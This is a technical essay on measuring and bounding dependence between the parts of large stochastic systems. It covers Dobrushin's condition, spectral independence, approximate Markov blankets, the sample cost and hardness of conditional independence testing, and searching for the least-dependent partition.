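Whether anything goes wrong at that point depends on the system. In one example, each bit in a group leans towards the majority. The odds that a given bit is 1 rise by about 2% for each other bit that is 1 and fall by about 2% for each other bit that is 0. This gives every pair an influence of 0.01.

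| Components | Sum of influences | Information shared by a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.49 | 0.0003 bits |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.008 bits |
| 101 | 1.00 | 0.008 bits |
| 200 | 1.99 | 0.74 bits |

The system does not change abruptly between 100 and 101 components, but by 200 it spends nearly all its time in one of two collective states, in which about 98% of the bits agree. Measuring pairwise influence would give 0.01 both in a group of 50 components that are nearly independent and in a group of 200 that behaves almost as a single bit.

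In other systems the condition is too strict. On a square grid where each component tends to match its four neighbours, Dobrushin's condition requires each influence to be below 0.25, but long-range order appears only when each influence reaches about 0.35. A component with many connections causes a bigger problem. Suppose a hub and each of 1,000 other components influence each other by 0.02, and those 1,000 don't directly influence one another. The influences on the hub sum to 20, far above the condition's limit of 1.

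Later versions handle hubs better. They put all the influences in a matrix and require its largest eigenvalue to be below one. This eigenvalue is the factor by which an effect grows, in the long run, with each step through the network. For the hub it is 0.02 × √1,000, or about 0.63, because an effect that spreads out from the hub has to return through the same weak links before it can spread out again. *Trickle-down Theorems via C-Lorentzian Polynomials II* (2025) calls this eigenvalue requirement the modern form of Dobrushin's condition.

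A fixed threshold on influence can work at any system size if each component has a limited number of neighbours. With at most 50 neighbours and an influence of at most 0.01 from each, α is at most 0.5 for any N. If every component influences every other, the threshold has to shrink as 1/N to keep α bounded.

### Spectral independence

Dobrushin's condition adds up worst cases that may never occur together. Anari, Liu and Oveis Gharan (2020), in *Spectral Independence in High-Dimensional Expanders and Applications to the Hardcore Model*, replaced them with a quantity that averages over the rest of the system. For two-valued components, it is

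Ψ(i,j) = P(j = 1 | i = 1) − P(j = 1 | i = 0)

For fair bits, Ψ(i,j) is the correlation coefficient. Unlike Dobrushin's influence, it can be nonzero for components with no direct connection, because it includes influence that passes through other components. A distribution is η-spectrally independent if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix Ψ is at most η. The full condition also requires a bound on the largest eigenvalue when the values of any subset of the components are known.

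If all the components are independent, the largest eigenvalue is zero. At the other extreme, Anari and colleagues describe a system of N components with two equally likely states. In one, the first half of the components are 1 and the rest are 0, and in the other the values are swapped. The largest eigenvalue of this system is N − 1. In the majority-following example, the largest eigenvalue is about 0.9 with 50 components and about 180 with 200.

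Their main theorem shows that bounds on these eigenvalues limit how many steps Glauber dynamics takes to become nearly independent of its starting state. If η stays constant as the system grows, that number grows no faster than a fixed power of N.

In a large system, a constant η also limits total pairwise dependence more tightly than a fixed threshold on each pair does. For fair bits, the eigenvalues of the matrix average zero and none is below −1. If none is above η, their squares average at most η, so the average squared correlation across all pairs is at most η/(N − 1). The mutual information summed over all pairs is then at most ηN/2 bits. With a million components and η = 1, that is 500,000 bits, whereas a threshold of 0.001 bits per pair would allow about 500 million.

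Spectral independence includes the requirement about known values so that it detects dependence the matrix alone can miss. For the system of 1,023 parities, every entry in the matrix is zero. But once an observer learns one parity, the others fall into pairs that determine each other, and the largest eigenvalue becomes 1. It rises to 3 after the observer learns two independent parities, and to 511 after nine.

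Checking spectral independence directly takes a lot of computation. Each two-valued component can be known to be 0, known to be 1, or unknown, so a system of N components has up to 3ᴺ matrices to check, or about 3.5 billion for N = 20, while Dobrushin's condition needs only one. In practice, mathematicians prove spectral independence from the rules of a model, and Dobrushin's condition is one way to do so. If the largest eigenvalue of the influence matrix is at most 1 − c, *Trickle-down Theorems* shows that η ≤ 2/c. For the hub above, η is at most about 5.4.

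The gain is clearest in the hardcore model, which places particles on a network so that no two are neighbours. A parameter λ sets how strongly the model favours more particles. If each site has at most Δ neighbours, the influence of each neighbour is λ/(1 + λ), and Dobrushin's condition requires λ to be below 1/(Δ − 1). Anari and colleagues proved that the eigenvalues stay bounded for any number of sites as long as λ is a fixed fraction below

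λ_c = (Δ − 1)^(Δ−1) / (Δ − 2)^Δ

With ten neighbours, Dobrushin's condition covers λ up to 0.11, the best earlier result for general networks reached 0.25, and the new result reaches 0.36. This range can't be extended much further, because distant sites can remain correlated above λ_c. The new result's guarantee is weak close to λ_c, since its bound on η may be enormous even though it doesn't depend on N.

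### How information fades along noisy links

Suppose a single bit travels along a chain of links, each of which flips it with probability δ. Its correlation with the original is 1 − 2δ after one link and (1 − 2δ)ᵏ after k links. If δ is 0.1, the correlation after 20 links is 0.012, which corresponds to about 0.0001 bits of mutual information. The leak between distant parts of a chain is therefore tiny even if neighbours share a lot of information.

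Branching can make up for this loss. Suppose a bit at the root of a tree sends a noisy copy to each of b branches, each branch does the same, and so on. After k levels there are bᵏ copies. Each of them carries at most (1 − 2δ)²ᵏ bits about the root, and all of them together carry at most

[b(1 − 2δ)²]ᵏ bits

Suppose a signal passes down a regular tree in which each node has b children, and each link flips the signal between its two values with probability δ. The information that nodes at a given depth carry about the root goes to zero with increasing depth if b(1 − 2δ)² is below one, but some survives at any depth if it is above one. Probabilists call this boundary the Kesten–Stigum threshold, and it is exact for a symmetric two-valued signal on a regular tree.

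With two branches and δ = 0.1, the quantity is 2 × 0.64 = 1.28, so the signal persists. The correlation between the root and the number of copies that equal 1 settles at about 0.66, although after 20 levels any single copy carries almost no information about the root. With δ = 0.2, the quantity is 2 × 0.36 = 0.72, and the signal fades. After 20 levels, more than a million copies together carry at most 0.0014 bits about the root. The threshold between the two cases is δ = 0.146.

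A weak link carries about 0.72(1 − 2δ)² bits, so the signal dies out if the number of branches, b, times the leak per link is below about 0.72 bits. With 100 branches, each link may leak up to about 0.007 bits. This threshold depends on the number of branches but not on the total number of components. Networks with loops are harder to analyse because copies of the same signal can meet again.

Dobrushin's condition fails in both examples. With δ = 0.2, each component inside the tree has three neighbours with an influence of 0.6 each, so the influences sum to 1.8. This failure reflects a real dependence, even though the signal dies out. If all the copies at the bottom are 1, the root is 1 with a probability of at least 87%, however deep the tree is. The copies almost never all equal 1 by chance, so this case contributes almost nothing to mutual information, which is an average. However, someone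 who could set all the copies at once would learn that the root is far from isolated.

### Near-decomposable systems

Leaks can also build up over time. Herbert Simon and Albert Ando studied this in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961) for systems made of blocks, with strong interactions inside each block and weak ones between blocks. They called such systems nearly decomposable. In a building, for example, the air in each room reaches an even temperature within minutes, while differences between rooms may last for hours.

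In a system of weakly linked blocks, each block first settles into its own internal balance, almost independently of the others. It then roughly keeps that balance while the weak links slowly move the blocks as wholes. An observer can therefore study each block in isolation over short periods and replace each block with a single summary variable over long ones.

In *Decomposability* (1977), Pierre-Jacques Courtois worked out how much error results from treating the blocks as independent. Let ε be the largest probability, from any state, of leaving the current block in one step. If ε is small enough compared with the rate at which each block settles, the error in the system's long-run probabilities is proportional to ε. The constant of proportionality depends on how quickly the blocks settle, so a slow block can make the approximation inaccurate even if ε is tiny.

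Suppose a system has two blocks and a probability of 0.001 per step of crossing from one to the other. The chance that it has crossed at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%, after 10 steps, and about 63% after 1,000 steps. An observer who treats the blocks as separate will therefore rarely be wrong over 10 steps but will usually miss a crossing over 1,000, even though the leak per step is the same. A claim that the blocks are separate units makes sense only for a stated time span.

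System size affects leaks through ε, which sums the probabilities of all exits from a block. If there are 100 other blocks and the probability of crossing to each is 0.001, then ε is 0.1, and the system has about a 65% chance of leaving its first block within ten steps. As with Dobrushin's condition, the sum of the connections must be limited, not just each connection.

### When mixing outpaces the leak

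If leaks add up over time, even very small ones eventually produce a large error. But if the influence of a system's past states fades over time, the effect of old errors fades too. *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 2013) uses this to show that the total error can stay bounded indefinitely.

Suppose an observer tracks a system with many parts, such as the cars on a freeway, from incomplete observations. Keeping the exact probabilities is usually infeasible, because even a few connections between the parts soon make all the variables dependent. In one small example, they all become dependent within three time steps, or two once the observer sees some evidence. The observer therefore treats the parts as independent after every step, which adds an error of at most ε each time, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence.

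Between approximations, the system's own randomness reduces the error. Take any two starting states and look at the probabilities they give for the next state. The overlap between them is the sum, over all possible next states, of the smaller of the two probabilities. The mixing rate, γ, is the smallest overlap for any pair of starting states. Boyen and Koller proved that each step shrinks the existing divergence by a factor of at least 1 − γ, so the expected error is at most

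ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + … ≤ ε/γ

If each step adds an error ε of 0.01 bits and the mixing rate γ is 0.1, the average error never exceeds 0.1 bits. Without mixing, the same errors could add up to 100 bits over 10,000 steps. The average is over possible observations, so the error may be much larger for a while after a very unlikely run of them.

This also limits the dependence between subsystems. Any distribution in which the subsystems are independent is at least as far from the true one as their total correlation, so their total correlation, given the observations, is at most ε/γ on average.

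The mixing rate γ can shrink exponentially as the system grows. For example, if N bits never interact and each flips with probability 0.05 per step, each bit has a mixing rate of 0.1, but Boyen and Koller show that the rate for the whole system is at most 0.2^(N/2). For 100 bits that is about 10⁻³⁵, which makes the bound useless. The rate is so small because it is defined by the worst pair of states, such as all zeros and all ones, which almost never lead to the same next state.

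They avoid this by using the structure of the approximation. If the subsystems really are independent, and the observer's approximation also treats them as independent, the error shrinks at the rate of the slowest subsystem, here 0.1 for any N. If the subsystems interact, with each depending on at most r subsystems and influencing at most q, the guaranteed rate is

γ* = (γ/r)^q

With γ = 0.1 and r = q = 2, γ* is 0.0025 and the error is at most 400ε. With r = q = 3, the bound rises to 27,000ε. N doesn't appear in the formula, but the bound grows steeply with the number of connections, especially outgoing ones. Boyen and Koller explain that a subsystem that influences many others leaves traces of its value in all of them, so the system is less likely to lose that information.

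The theorem stops errors from accumulating over time but not across subsystems, so the bound can still depend on N through ε, which measures the error for the whole system. If each subsystem adds its own small error at every step, ε grows with the number of subsystems even though γ* stays fixed.

Boyen and Koller tested the method on models of a water purification plant and of freeway traffic. It was orders of magnitude faster than exact tracking and only slightly less accurate.

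### Do large sparse systems have approximate Markov blankets?

If sparse connections and constant mixing keep dependence local, approximate Markov blankets might be common in large systems even though exact ones are rare in small ones. Proponents of the free energy principle call a version of this idea the sparse coupling conjecture.

In a system at thermodynamic equilibrium, the boundary is an exact blanket if no energy term directly links inside and outside. The probability of a state depends on its energy, so the inside and outside are then independent once the boundary is known. Living things, however, constantly use energy and are not at equilibrium. Their influences can run in loops, with one component affecting another more strongly than it is affected in return.

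Aguilera and colleagues calculated that in their linear systems, with equal noise on every component, such loops leave the inside and outside conditionally independent to first order in the coupling strength. The second-order terms make them dependent, unless the coupling happens to cancel those terms or has a special layout, such as a one-way circle or a boundary with two layers.

These second-order terms can be very small. If the inside, the outside, the sensory state and the active state are one component each, and every permitted coupling has a strength of 0.1 relative to the rate at which a component returns to its average, the formula leaves a correlation of about 0.005 between inside and outside once the boundary is known. This corresponds to roughly 0.00002 bits. So although the same calculation shows that exact blankets are rare, approximate ones are easy to find, at least when the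 coupling is weak and the boundary is small. If the boundary has more components, coupled at the same strength, the terms add up unless they have opposite signs.

*Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* argues that missing connections are likely to produce a Markov blanket in high dimensions. In a linear system with Gaussian noise, whether an inside component and an outside component are conditionally independent depends on a sum of products. Each product has one factor for the circulating part of the system's motion and one for a statistical dependence. If interactions are local, most of these factors are zero. When there are many components, two nonzero factors rarely fall in the same product, so the sum is usually zero.

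This works for a single pair, but a blanket requires it to work for every pair. Suppose each list has 10,000 entries, with ten nonzero entries in random places. Two lists then have about a 1% chance of overlapping. With 1,000 components inside and 1,000 outside, there are a million pairs, so about 10,000 would fail. More pairs fail as the system grows, even though they make up a smaller share of the total. Real interactions also aren't placed at random, and the overlaps probably concentrate near the boundary, where a leak is most likely to matter.

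*Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems* (Sakthivadivel, 2022) proposes accepting some failures. It adds up the same products into a "blanket index", which is zero for an exact blanket and small for a weak one. A weak blanket need only separate the variables that an observer wants to measure, on the timescale at which those variables change. Much like Simon and Ando, Sakthivadivel argues that fast exchanges between a system and its surroundings average out over longer periods.

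The main theorem divides the sum for each pair by the largest value it could have, h(n − 1), where n is the number of dimensions and h is the largest possible size of a single product. The probability that the result exceeds a tolerance ε is then less than

2e^(−(n−1)ε²/2)

With 10,001 dimensions and a tolerance of ε = 0.1, the chance that a given pair exceeds the tolerance is less than 10⁻²¹. Across 16 million pairs, the chance that any pair exceeds it is below 10⁻¹⁴.

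The proof requires the system to have widely separated timescales and a steady state. It also requires the products to average zero, stay within a fixed limit and be independent of one another. A corollary allows some dependence among the products, but the guarantee weakens as the dependence spreads. In a nonlinear system, the index gains extra terms, and the condition for an exact blanket must hold in every state.

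The sum determines whether two components are conditionally independent, but the index divides it by h(n − 1), so a tolerance of 0.1 in 10,001 dimensions allows the sum to reach 1,000h. Suppose each product is +h or −h with equal probability, which satisfies the proof's assumptions about the products. The sum will then typically be about 100h in 10,001 dimensions and about 1,000h in a million. As the system grows, the normalized index falls from 0.01 to 0.001 while the actual dependence increases.

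Sakthivadivel acknowledges that the proof establishes only how blanketed a system is relative to its size and considers this enough for the weaker conjecture, but it isn't enough for a criterion with a fixed threshold in bits. The sum can also stay small if the total coupling of each component stays bounded as the system grows, but then that bound provides the guarantee, as in Dobrushin's condition.

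Simulations also provide some direct evidence. Karl Friston, who developed the free energy principle, had responded to the original critique by arguing that linear dynamics and equilibrium describe living systems poorly. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues, 2022) therefore tested two nonlinear systems. Its co-authors included Conor Heins, who also co-wrote *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*.

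The first system was a pair of Lorenz systems (simple sets of equations with chaotic behaviour) coupled through one variable each. An earlier paper had found a Markov blanket between them by assuming the probabilities were Gaussian. Without that assumption, the conditional mutual information between the two interiors was clearly above zero, but it was close to zero when the researchers removed the coupling.

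The other was a network of six two-valued components with no direct connections between inside and outside. It was small enough for the researchers to calculate its probabilities exactly, which they did for 10,000 random sets of couplings. When the couplings were equal in both directions, the system reached equilibrium and the leak was exactly zero. Unequal couplings produced a leak that tended to be larger the further the system was from equilibrium, and was especially noticeable near the transition between ordered and disordered behaviour.

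Sakthivadivel replied that these results show weakened blankets out of equilibrium, and so do not count against the idea. That seems fair, since a nonzero leak rules out only an exact blanket. But the simulations do not support the claim about high dimensions either, because both systems have only six variables. Aguilera and colleagues describe the idea that high dimensionality guarantees blankets as speculation that larger simulations could test.

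Such a test would be hard to run the same way. For the Lorenz systems, the researchers divided the range of each variable into 25 intervals and counted how many of ten million simulated trajectories fell into each combination. Six variables give about 244 million combinations, and twelve would give about 6 × 10¹⁶.

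## What it costs to test for independence

Dividing a system into independent subsystems takes many observations, many tests and a search for the partition whose parts depend on each other least. For continuous variables, no number of observations is enough to test conditional independence without prior assumptions about the system.

### Observations for one test

Suppose two fair bits agree 51% of the time, a leak of about 0.0003 bits. A test that detects this leak 80% of the time, and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the bits are independent, needs about 20,000 observations. For a weak leak of ε bits between two bits, the test needs roughly 5.7/ε observations, so halving the leak doubles the number needed.

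That is the number of observations needed to distinguish a leak from zero. To apply a threshold, the observer must instead distinguish a leak just below ε from one just above it. If the second leak is 10% larger than the first, the two correlations differ by only about 5%, and the same error rates require about eight million observations.

Larger subsystems cost more. Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, worked out how many observations it takes to tell zero mutual information from at least ε, with a two-thirds chance of being right. They accept either answer for leaks in between. If one subsystem has d₁ possible states and the other has d₂, with d₁ at least as large as d₂, the number is proportional to the smaller of

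d₁^(3/4) × d₂^(1/4) / ε  and  d₁^(2/3) × d₂^(1/3) / ε^(4/3)

apart from logarithmic factors. With d states on each side and ε below one, this is d/ε. The test pairs the first subsystem's state from one observation with the second's from another, which produces data from a system whose halves are independent, and then checks whether the real and re-paired data follow the same distribution. This is much cheaper than estimating the probabilities of all d² joint states. But d doubles with every bit added to each subsystem. Ignoring constants and logarithms, two subsystems of ten bits need about 100,000 observations at ε = 0.01, and two subsystems of 40 bits need about 10¹⁴. Seyfried and colleagues also proved a matching lower limit, so a cleverer test can't do much better without further assumptions.

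Conditional independence is harder to test because observations can be re-paired only within a single state of the blanket. If two observations have the same blanket state, the observer can swap their outside states and get two new observations in which inside and outside are related only through the blanket. But a rare blanket state may never turn up twice. The method of Seyfried and colleagues uses whatever repeats occur among the rare states, and they had to design a new test for the slightly correlated data that result.

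When the inside, outside and blanket have d states each, their method needs about d^(7/4)/ε observations. With ten bits in each part and ε = 0.01, that is about 19 million, while learning the full distribution would take on the order of a billion. A large blanket requires many observations even if the parts it separates are tiny. For one bit on each side of a 40-bit blanket, the formula gives about 5 × 10¹², and in this case their lower limit on the number of observations needed has the same form. They conjecture that their formula is the best possible in general but have proved it only in part.

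All these figures assume independent observations. Successive states of a running system usually depend on each other, so the observer must either restart the system before each observation or wait between observations for the effect of its earlier state to fade.

### Why no general test works for continuous variables

If a blanket has finitely many states, an observer who waits long enough will see any of them twice. But continuous quantities such as voltages, concentrations and positions never repeat exactly, and Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that this rules out a general test of conditional independence.

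A test of conditional independence is valid if it rejects at most 5% of the time when X and Y are independent given Z, for every continuous distribution of the three. Shah and Peters proved that any valid test also rejects at most 5% of the time when X and Y are dependent given Z, so it detects dependence no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time. This holds for every dependent distribution, any number of observations, and any other percentage in place of 5%.

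The proof encodes X in Z. Suppose X and Y are the same fair bit and Z is an unrelated random number between 0 and 1. X and Y share a full bit of information given Z, so a good test should reject conditional independence. If we write Z in binary and replace its 1,000th digit with the value of X, Z changes by at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ but now determines X, so Y adds no information about X once Z is known. The altered system is therefore conditionally independent, and a valid test can reject independence for it at most 5% of the time. Its data are almost identical to the original data, so the test can reject independence for the original system little more than 5% of the time.

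An observer could build a test that inspects the 1,000th digit. Shah and Peters therefore consider many hiding places and show that any given test fails on at least one of them.

Shah and Peters proved that some dependent distributions are at a total variation distance of at least 1/24 from every conditionally independent one, so the theorem doesn't hold merely because every dependent distribution is close to an independent one. Some event distinguishes such a distribution from any given conditionally independent one, but the observer doesn't know which event to look for.

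Digits that the observer can't see can also hide a dependence. Let X and Y be independent fair bits, and set the 1,000th digit of Z to 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. X and Y look independent whether or not the observer takes the visible digits of Z into account, but given the exact value of Z, each determines the other. An observer with limited precision can therefore mistake a real boundary for a leaky one, or fail to detect that a boundary leaks completely.

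Adding a tolerance does not help. A test that must accept every leak up to ε must also accept a leak of zero, so the theorem still applies.

To test plain independence, where there is no Z, the observer can shuffle the Y values among the observations, which breaks any link with X, and compare the real data with many shuffled copies. This controls false alarms for every distribution. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to criteria based only on mutual information or total correlation, but it does apply to Markov blankets and Critch's infiltration.

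Shuffling also works if Z has only a few values, because the observer can shuffle among samples that share the same value. Computers store numbers to a finite precision, so every blanket inside a computer has finitely many values. But three 32-bit numbers have about 8 × 10²⁸ possible combinations, and an observer will rarely see the same one twice. Rounding Z to a few digits makes values repeat, but it also changes what the observer is testing, since X and Y may be independent given Z but dependent given a rounded Z.

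### A weaker guarantee

Many standard tests meet a weaker standard than the one Shah and Peters required. For each distribution, the false alarm rate of these tests falls to 5% as observations accumulate, but the number of observations needed can vary without limit between distributions. The t-test for whether an average is zero meets only this weaker standard. No test of a zero average can meet the stricter standard and still have any power, yet the t-test eventually detects every nonzero average if the variance is finite. Perhaps a test of conditional independence could do the same. Two published papers had claimed or implied that one could, but their proofs contained errors.

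Sutherland (2026) proved in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* that no such test exists. The proof first divides the range of Z into narrow stripes. X and Y are both low in every other stripe and both high in the rest. They are independent given Z, but when there is too little data to resolve the stripes, they seem to rise and fall together near every value of Z. Sutherland then places infinitely many striped regions side by side, each less likely than the one before, and each with stripes fine enough to make the test fail at a particular sample size. If the test eventually detected every real dependence, it would also keep wrongly reporting dependence in this system at ever larger sample sizes.

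Sutherland also constructed a test that has some power against every dependence under the weaker guarantee. It uses a measure of conditional dependence, Δ, which runs from 0 to 1 and is zero only under conditional independence. The observer picks a threshold δ, and in the long run the test rejects with probability

0.05 + 0.95 × Δ/δ

or with certainty once Δ reaches δ. If δ is 0.1, a dependence of 0.02 leads to rejection 24% of the time. This suits a criterion with a tolerance fairly well, because the test eventually catches every leak above the threshold. Unfortunately nobody can say in advance how long "eventually" is, and Δ is not measured in bits.

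### How tests fail on ordinary data

The thousandth digit of a real boundary's value probably carries little information. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) looked for more ordinary reasons why popular tests fail in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*.

Some tests of whether X and Y are independent given Z predict X and Y separately from Z, then check whether the errors of the two predictions are related. If X and Y are independent given Z, perfect predictions leave unrelated errors. But if both predictions miss the same bump in the effect of Z, both sets of errors contain it, and the observer sees a dependence between X and Y that isn't there. In one experiment, the false alarm rate was 21% when the features of Z used for prediction were also the ones that could carry the dependence, and 10% when the two sets of features were separate.

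Collecting more data can make the test worse. If the predictions stay the same while the number of test observations n grows, the test statistic settles at a positive value but the cutoff for rejection shrinks as 1/n, so the observer eventually rejects every time.

These tests can also miss real dependence. He et al. give an example in which the correlation between X and Y, after removing the effect of Z, follows a sine wave as Z changes. The positive and negative correlations average to zero, so a test of the average doesn't detect the dependence. A kernel test can do better by giving more weight to pairs of observations with similar values of Z, but someone has to choose how close those values must be. If the range is too wide, the correlations still cancel out, and if it is too narrow, it contains too few observations.

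Choosing the window with the strongest signal increases the test's power, but it also tends to pick out places where the prediction errors happen to line up. He and colleagues found that false alarms rose sharply for some windows when they fitted the predictions to 200 observations, but stayed under control with 1,000. They also proved that an observer who knows the true average effect of Z can build a valid test that detects any fixed dependence, given enough data. So the difficulty lies in learning how X and Y depend on Z. For a proposed agent, that means learning how the inside and outside each respond to the boundary before testing whether anything else passes between them.

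### Large leaks and many dimensions

It is also difficult to establish that a leak is large. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that a lower limit on mutual information that holds with 99% confidence for any distribution will almost never exceed 2 ln n + 5 nats, where n is the number of observations and a nat is about 1.44 bits. For a million observations, this is about 47 bits. Certifying a leak of 100 bits would take about 9 × 10¹³ observations.

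The proof relies on states too rare to appear twice in a sample. If a system has a long tail of such states, the tail could be replaced with a much shorter one of about n² equally likely states, and a sample of n observations would still probably contain no repeats from it. An observer can't tell the two systems apart from the sample, but the second has an entropy of only about 2 ln n, and mutual information can't exceed entropy. A lower bound on mutual information that has to hold for the second system must therefore be low for the first as well.

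This limit matters more for comparing partitions of a large system than for deciding whether a leak exceeds 0.01 bits. With a million observations, an observer can't certify that a cut leaks more than 47 bits, whether it actually leaks 60 or 200. Some widely used neural-network estimators maximise a lower bound on mutual information and so face the same limit. McAllester and Stratos found an error in a published proof that one of these estimators needs only a moderate number of observations. They recommend estimating two entropies separately and subtracting one from the other. This did better in their synthetic experiments, but it comes with no guarantee, and the result may be too high or too low.

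Another reason tests based on kernels or distances lose power as variables are added is that noise accumulates across pairs of variables. Suppose X and Y have D independent coordinates each, and one coordinate of X has a correlation of 0.1 with one coordinate of Y. A test that adds up the squared correlations of all D² pairs also adds up their noise. The test needs about 420 observations for the real correlation to stand three standard deviations above that noise when D is 1, and about 420,000 when D is 1,000. Distance tests and the usual Gaussian kernels behave in much the same way in high dimensions, where points are all nearly the same distance apart.

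The loss depends on how the dependence is spread across coordinates. If every coordinate of X had the same correlation with its partner in Y, the signal would grow as fast as the noise. When only one pair is correlated, the largest correlation is a better test statistic than the sum, and Shah and Peters use it in the multivariate version of their test. About 5,500 observations are then enough for D = 1,000. The largest correlation does not detect dependence that is absent from every individual pair, such as the parities described earlier.

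### How many tests there are

There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs of components to test. The observer may also need to test each pair given every subset of the other N − 2 components, which multiplies the number of tests by 2^(N−2). There are 2^(N−1) − 1 ways to divide the components into two groups. To look for Markov blankets, the observer has to assign every component to the inside, the boundary or the outside, which can be done in about 3ᴺ/2 ways if swapping inside and outside makes no difference.

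| What the observer checks | Number for N = 40 |
|---|---|
| Pairs | 780 |
| Pairs, given up to three other components | 7,158,840 |
| Pairs, given any set of other components | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Two-way partitions | 5.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Inside, boundary and outside | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Partitions into any number of groups | 1.6 × 10³⁵ |

Checking every two-way partition of 40 components at a million partitions per second takes about six days. For 50 components, it takes almost 18 years.

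Running many tests also produces false alarms. If all 40 components are independent and each test has a false alarm rate of 5%, the observer should expect 39 of the 780 pairs to look dependent. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. This requires more observations, but their number grows much more slowly than the number of tests, so running many tests is mainly a problem of computing time. For the bits that agree 51% of the time, guarding against false alarms in 780 tests roughly triples the number of observations, and guarding against them in 5.5 × 10¹¹ tests multiplies it by about nine.

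The exception is conditioning on large sets, where each test also needs many observations. Testing one pair of bits given the other 38 at ε = 0.01 takes about 10¹² observations, according to the formula for conditional tests.

### Searching for the least-dependent partition

Instead of comparing every partition with a threshold, an observer can look for the one that leaves the least dependence. *Some ways to see two in one* (2013) proposes this as a way to find agents in a small artificial universe. It models the universe as a finite Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities, and prefers the division into subsystems with the lowest stochastic interaction. Stochastic interaction is the uncertainty about each subsystem's next state given its own present state, summed over the subsystems, minus the uncertainty about the whole system's next state given its whole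 present state:

SI = Σ H(Xᵢ′ | Xᵢ) − H(X′ | X)

A prime marks the next state. The quantity is zero if treating the subsystems separately loses no predictive information. An undivided system always scores zero, so the search has to require at least two parts.

The result depends on which variables the observer starts with. For example, let U and V be two fair bits that each flip with probability 0.1 per step, independently of each other. Their stochastic interaction is zero. Another observer records U and a bit W that shows whether U and V differ. These two bits carry the same information about the system, but W flips with probability 0.18, and the stochastic interaction is 0.469 + 0.680 − 0.938, or about 0.21 bits. *Some ways to see two in one* stresses this dependence on how the state space is split into variables, and lets the search cover different splits. Four states can form two bits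 in three different ways, and eight states can form three bits in 840. For ten bits, the number of ways has more than 2,600 digits.

Integrated information theory, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness, uses a related search over ways to divide a fixed set of components. It measures what a system does as a whole beyond what its parts do separately. It takes this measurement at the minimum information partition, the division that loses the least information, so that two unrelated systems side by side don't get a high score. Versions of the theory define the loss differently, and the definition determines how hard the search is.

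For plain mutual information, the search is easy. Let f(S) be the mutual information between a group S and everything else. This function is submodular, which means that adding a component to a large group raises f by no more than adding it to a smaller group inside the large one. In the 1990s, Maurice Queyranne published a polynomial-time algorithm for minimizing any submodular function that always has the same value for S and its complement, as f does.

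The algorithm starts with any component and puts the others in order after it. At each step it adds the component u for which f(group plus u) − f(u alone) is smallest, where the group is the components already chosen. Queyranne proved that no cut separating the last two components has a smaller leak than the cut that isolates the last one. The algorithm records that leak, merges the last two components into one, and starts again. After N − 1 rounds, the smallest recorded leak is the smallest for any cut of the system. With 40 components this takes roughly 11,000 evaluations of f instead of 550 billion.

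The cut with the smallest leak is often uninteresting. In the earlier example of 2,001 noisy copies of a hidden bit, isolating one copy leaks 0.027 bits, while splitting the system into halves leaks about one bit, so the search separates a single copy from the rest. To prevent this, the observer can divide the leak by the number of components in the smaller group. A split into halves then scores lowest, at 0.001 bits per component, but every such split scores about the same, so this method doesn't identify a real unit either.

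Dividing by group size also makes the function no longer submodular. Stochastic interaction isn't submodular in general either, because it contains differences between entropies. An observer can still run Queyranne's algorithm on these measures, and it may find a good partition, but there is no guarantee that a better one doesn't exist. Requiring groups of equal size leaves f unchanged but also makes the problem hard. Suppose that every two linked components in a network share a private random bit. The leak across a cut then equals the number of links it severs, and finding the equal split that severs the fewest links is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

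If the blanket Z is fixed, the conditional leak I(S; rest | Z) is still submodular, so the fast search still works. It no longer works if the observer also has to find the blanket.

Each evaluation of f also requires estimating the entropy of a large group. For 40 independent fair bits and a million observations, almost every observation of the whole system is unique, so the observed frequencies give an entropy estimate of 19.9 bits instead of 40. The estimate for each half is 19.1 bits. The estimated leak is therefore 18.3 bits between the halves and about one bit between a single bit and the other 39, when the true value of both is zero. A fast search using these estimates would find a meaningless partition.

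### What makes testing feasible again

The most common remedy is to assume that the distributions of X and Y change smoothly, and only slowly, as Z changes. Two observations with nearly equal Z are then almost as good as two with the same Z. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026) study tests that sort the observations into bins with similar Z and shuffle X within each bin, in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*. An earlier version used about n^(2/5) bins for n observations, or 251 for a million. Chen and colleagues show that bins of only two observations lose at most a constant factor of power if the joint distribution of X and Y is smooth in Z. Within each pair, the observer guesses which X goes with which Y. If X and Y are independent given Z, the guess should be right about half the time.

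The false alarm rate then depends on how much the distributions change within a bin, which becomes a serious problem for large blankets. Banerjee (2025), in *Conditional Independence Testing Using Exchangeable Pairs*, notes that with n observations in d dimensions, the distance between neighbours shrinks only as n^(−1/d). Bringing neighbours within about a tenth of the range takes around ten observations in one dimension and 10²⁰ in twenty.

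Shah and Peters's own test requires less than full smoothness. It compares prediction errors, and it controls false alarms in large samples if the product of the two mean squared errors in estimating the average effect of Z shrinks faster than 1/n and some milder conditions hold. Each prediction can therefore improve fairly slowly as n grows. However, the test detects only dependence that leaves a nonzero average covariance, so it would miss the sine wave.

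An observer who knows exactly how X depends on Z doesn't need to assume smoothness. For each observation, they can draw a fake X from its known distribution given Z. The fake X is related to Y only through Z, so any difference between the distributions of the real and fake data means that X and Y are dependent given Z. In Banerjee's version, the estimate of this difference is off by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−nt²/32), whatever the number of variables. About 12,000 observations are enough to estimate the difference to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. But the true difference may shrink as variables are added, so the same accuracy doesn't guarantee the same power.

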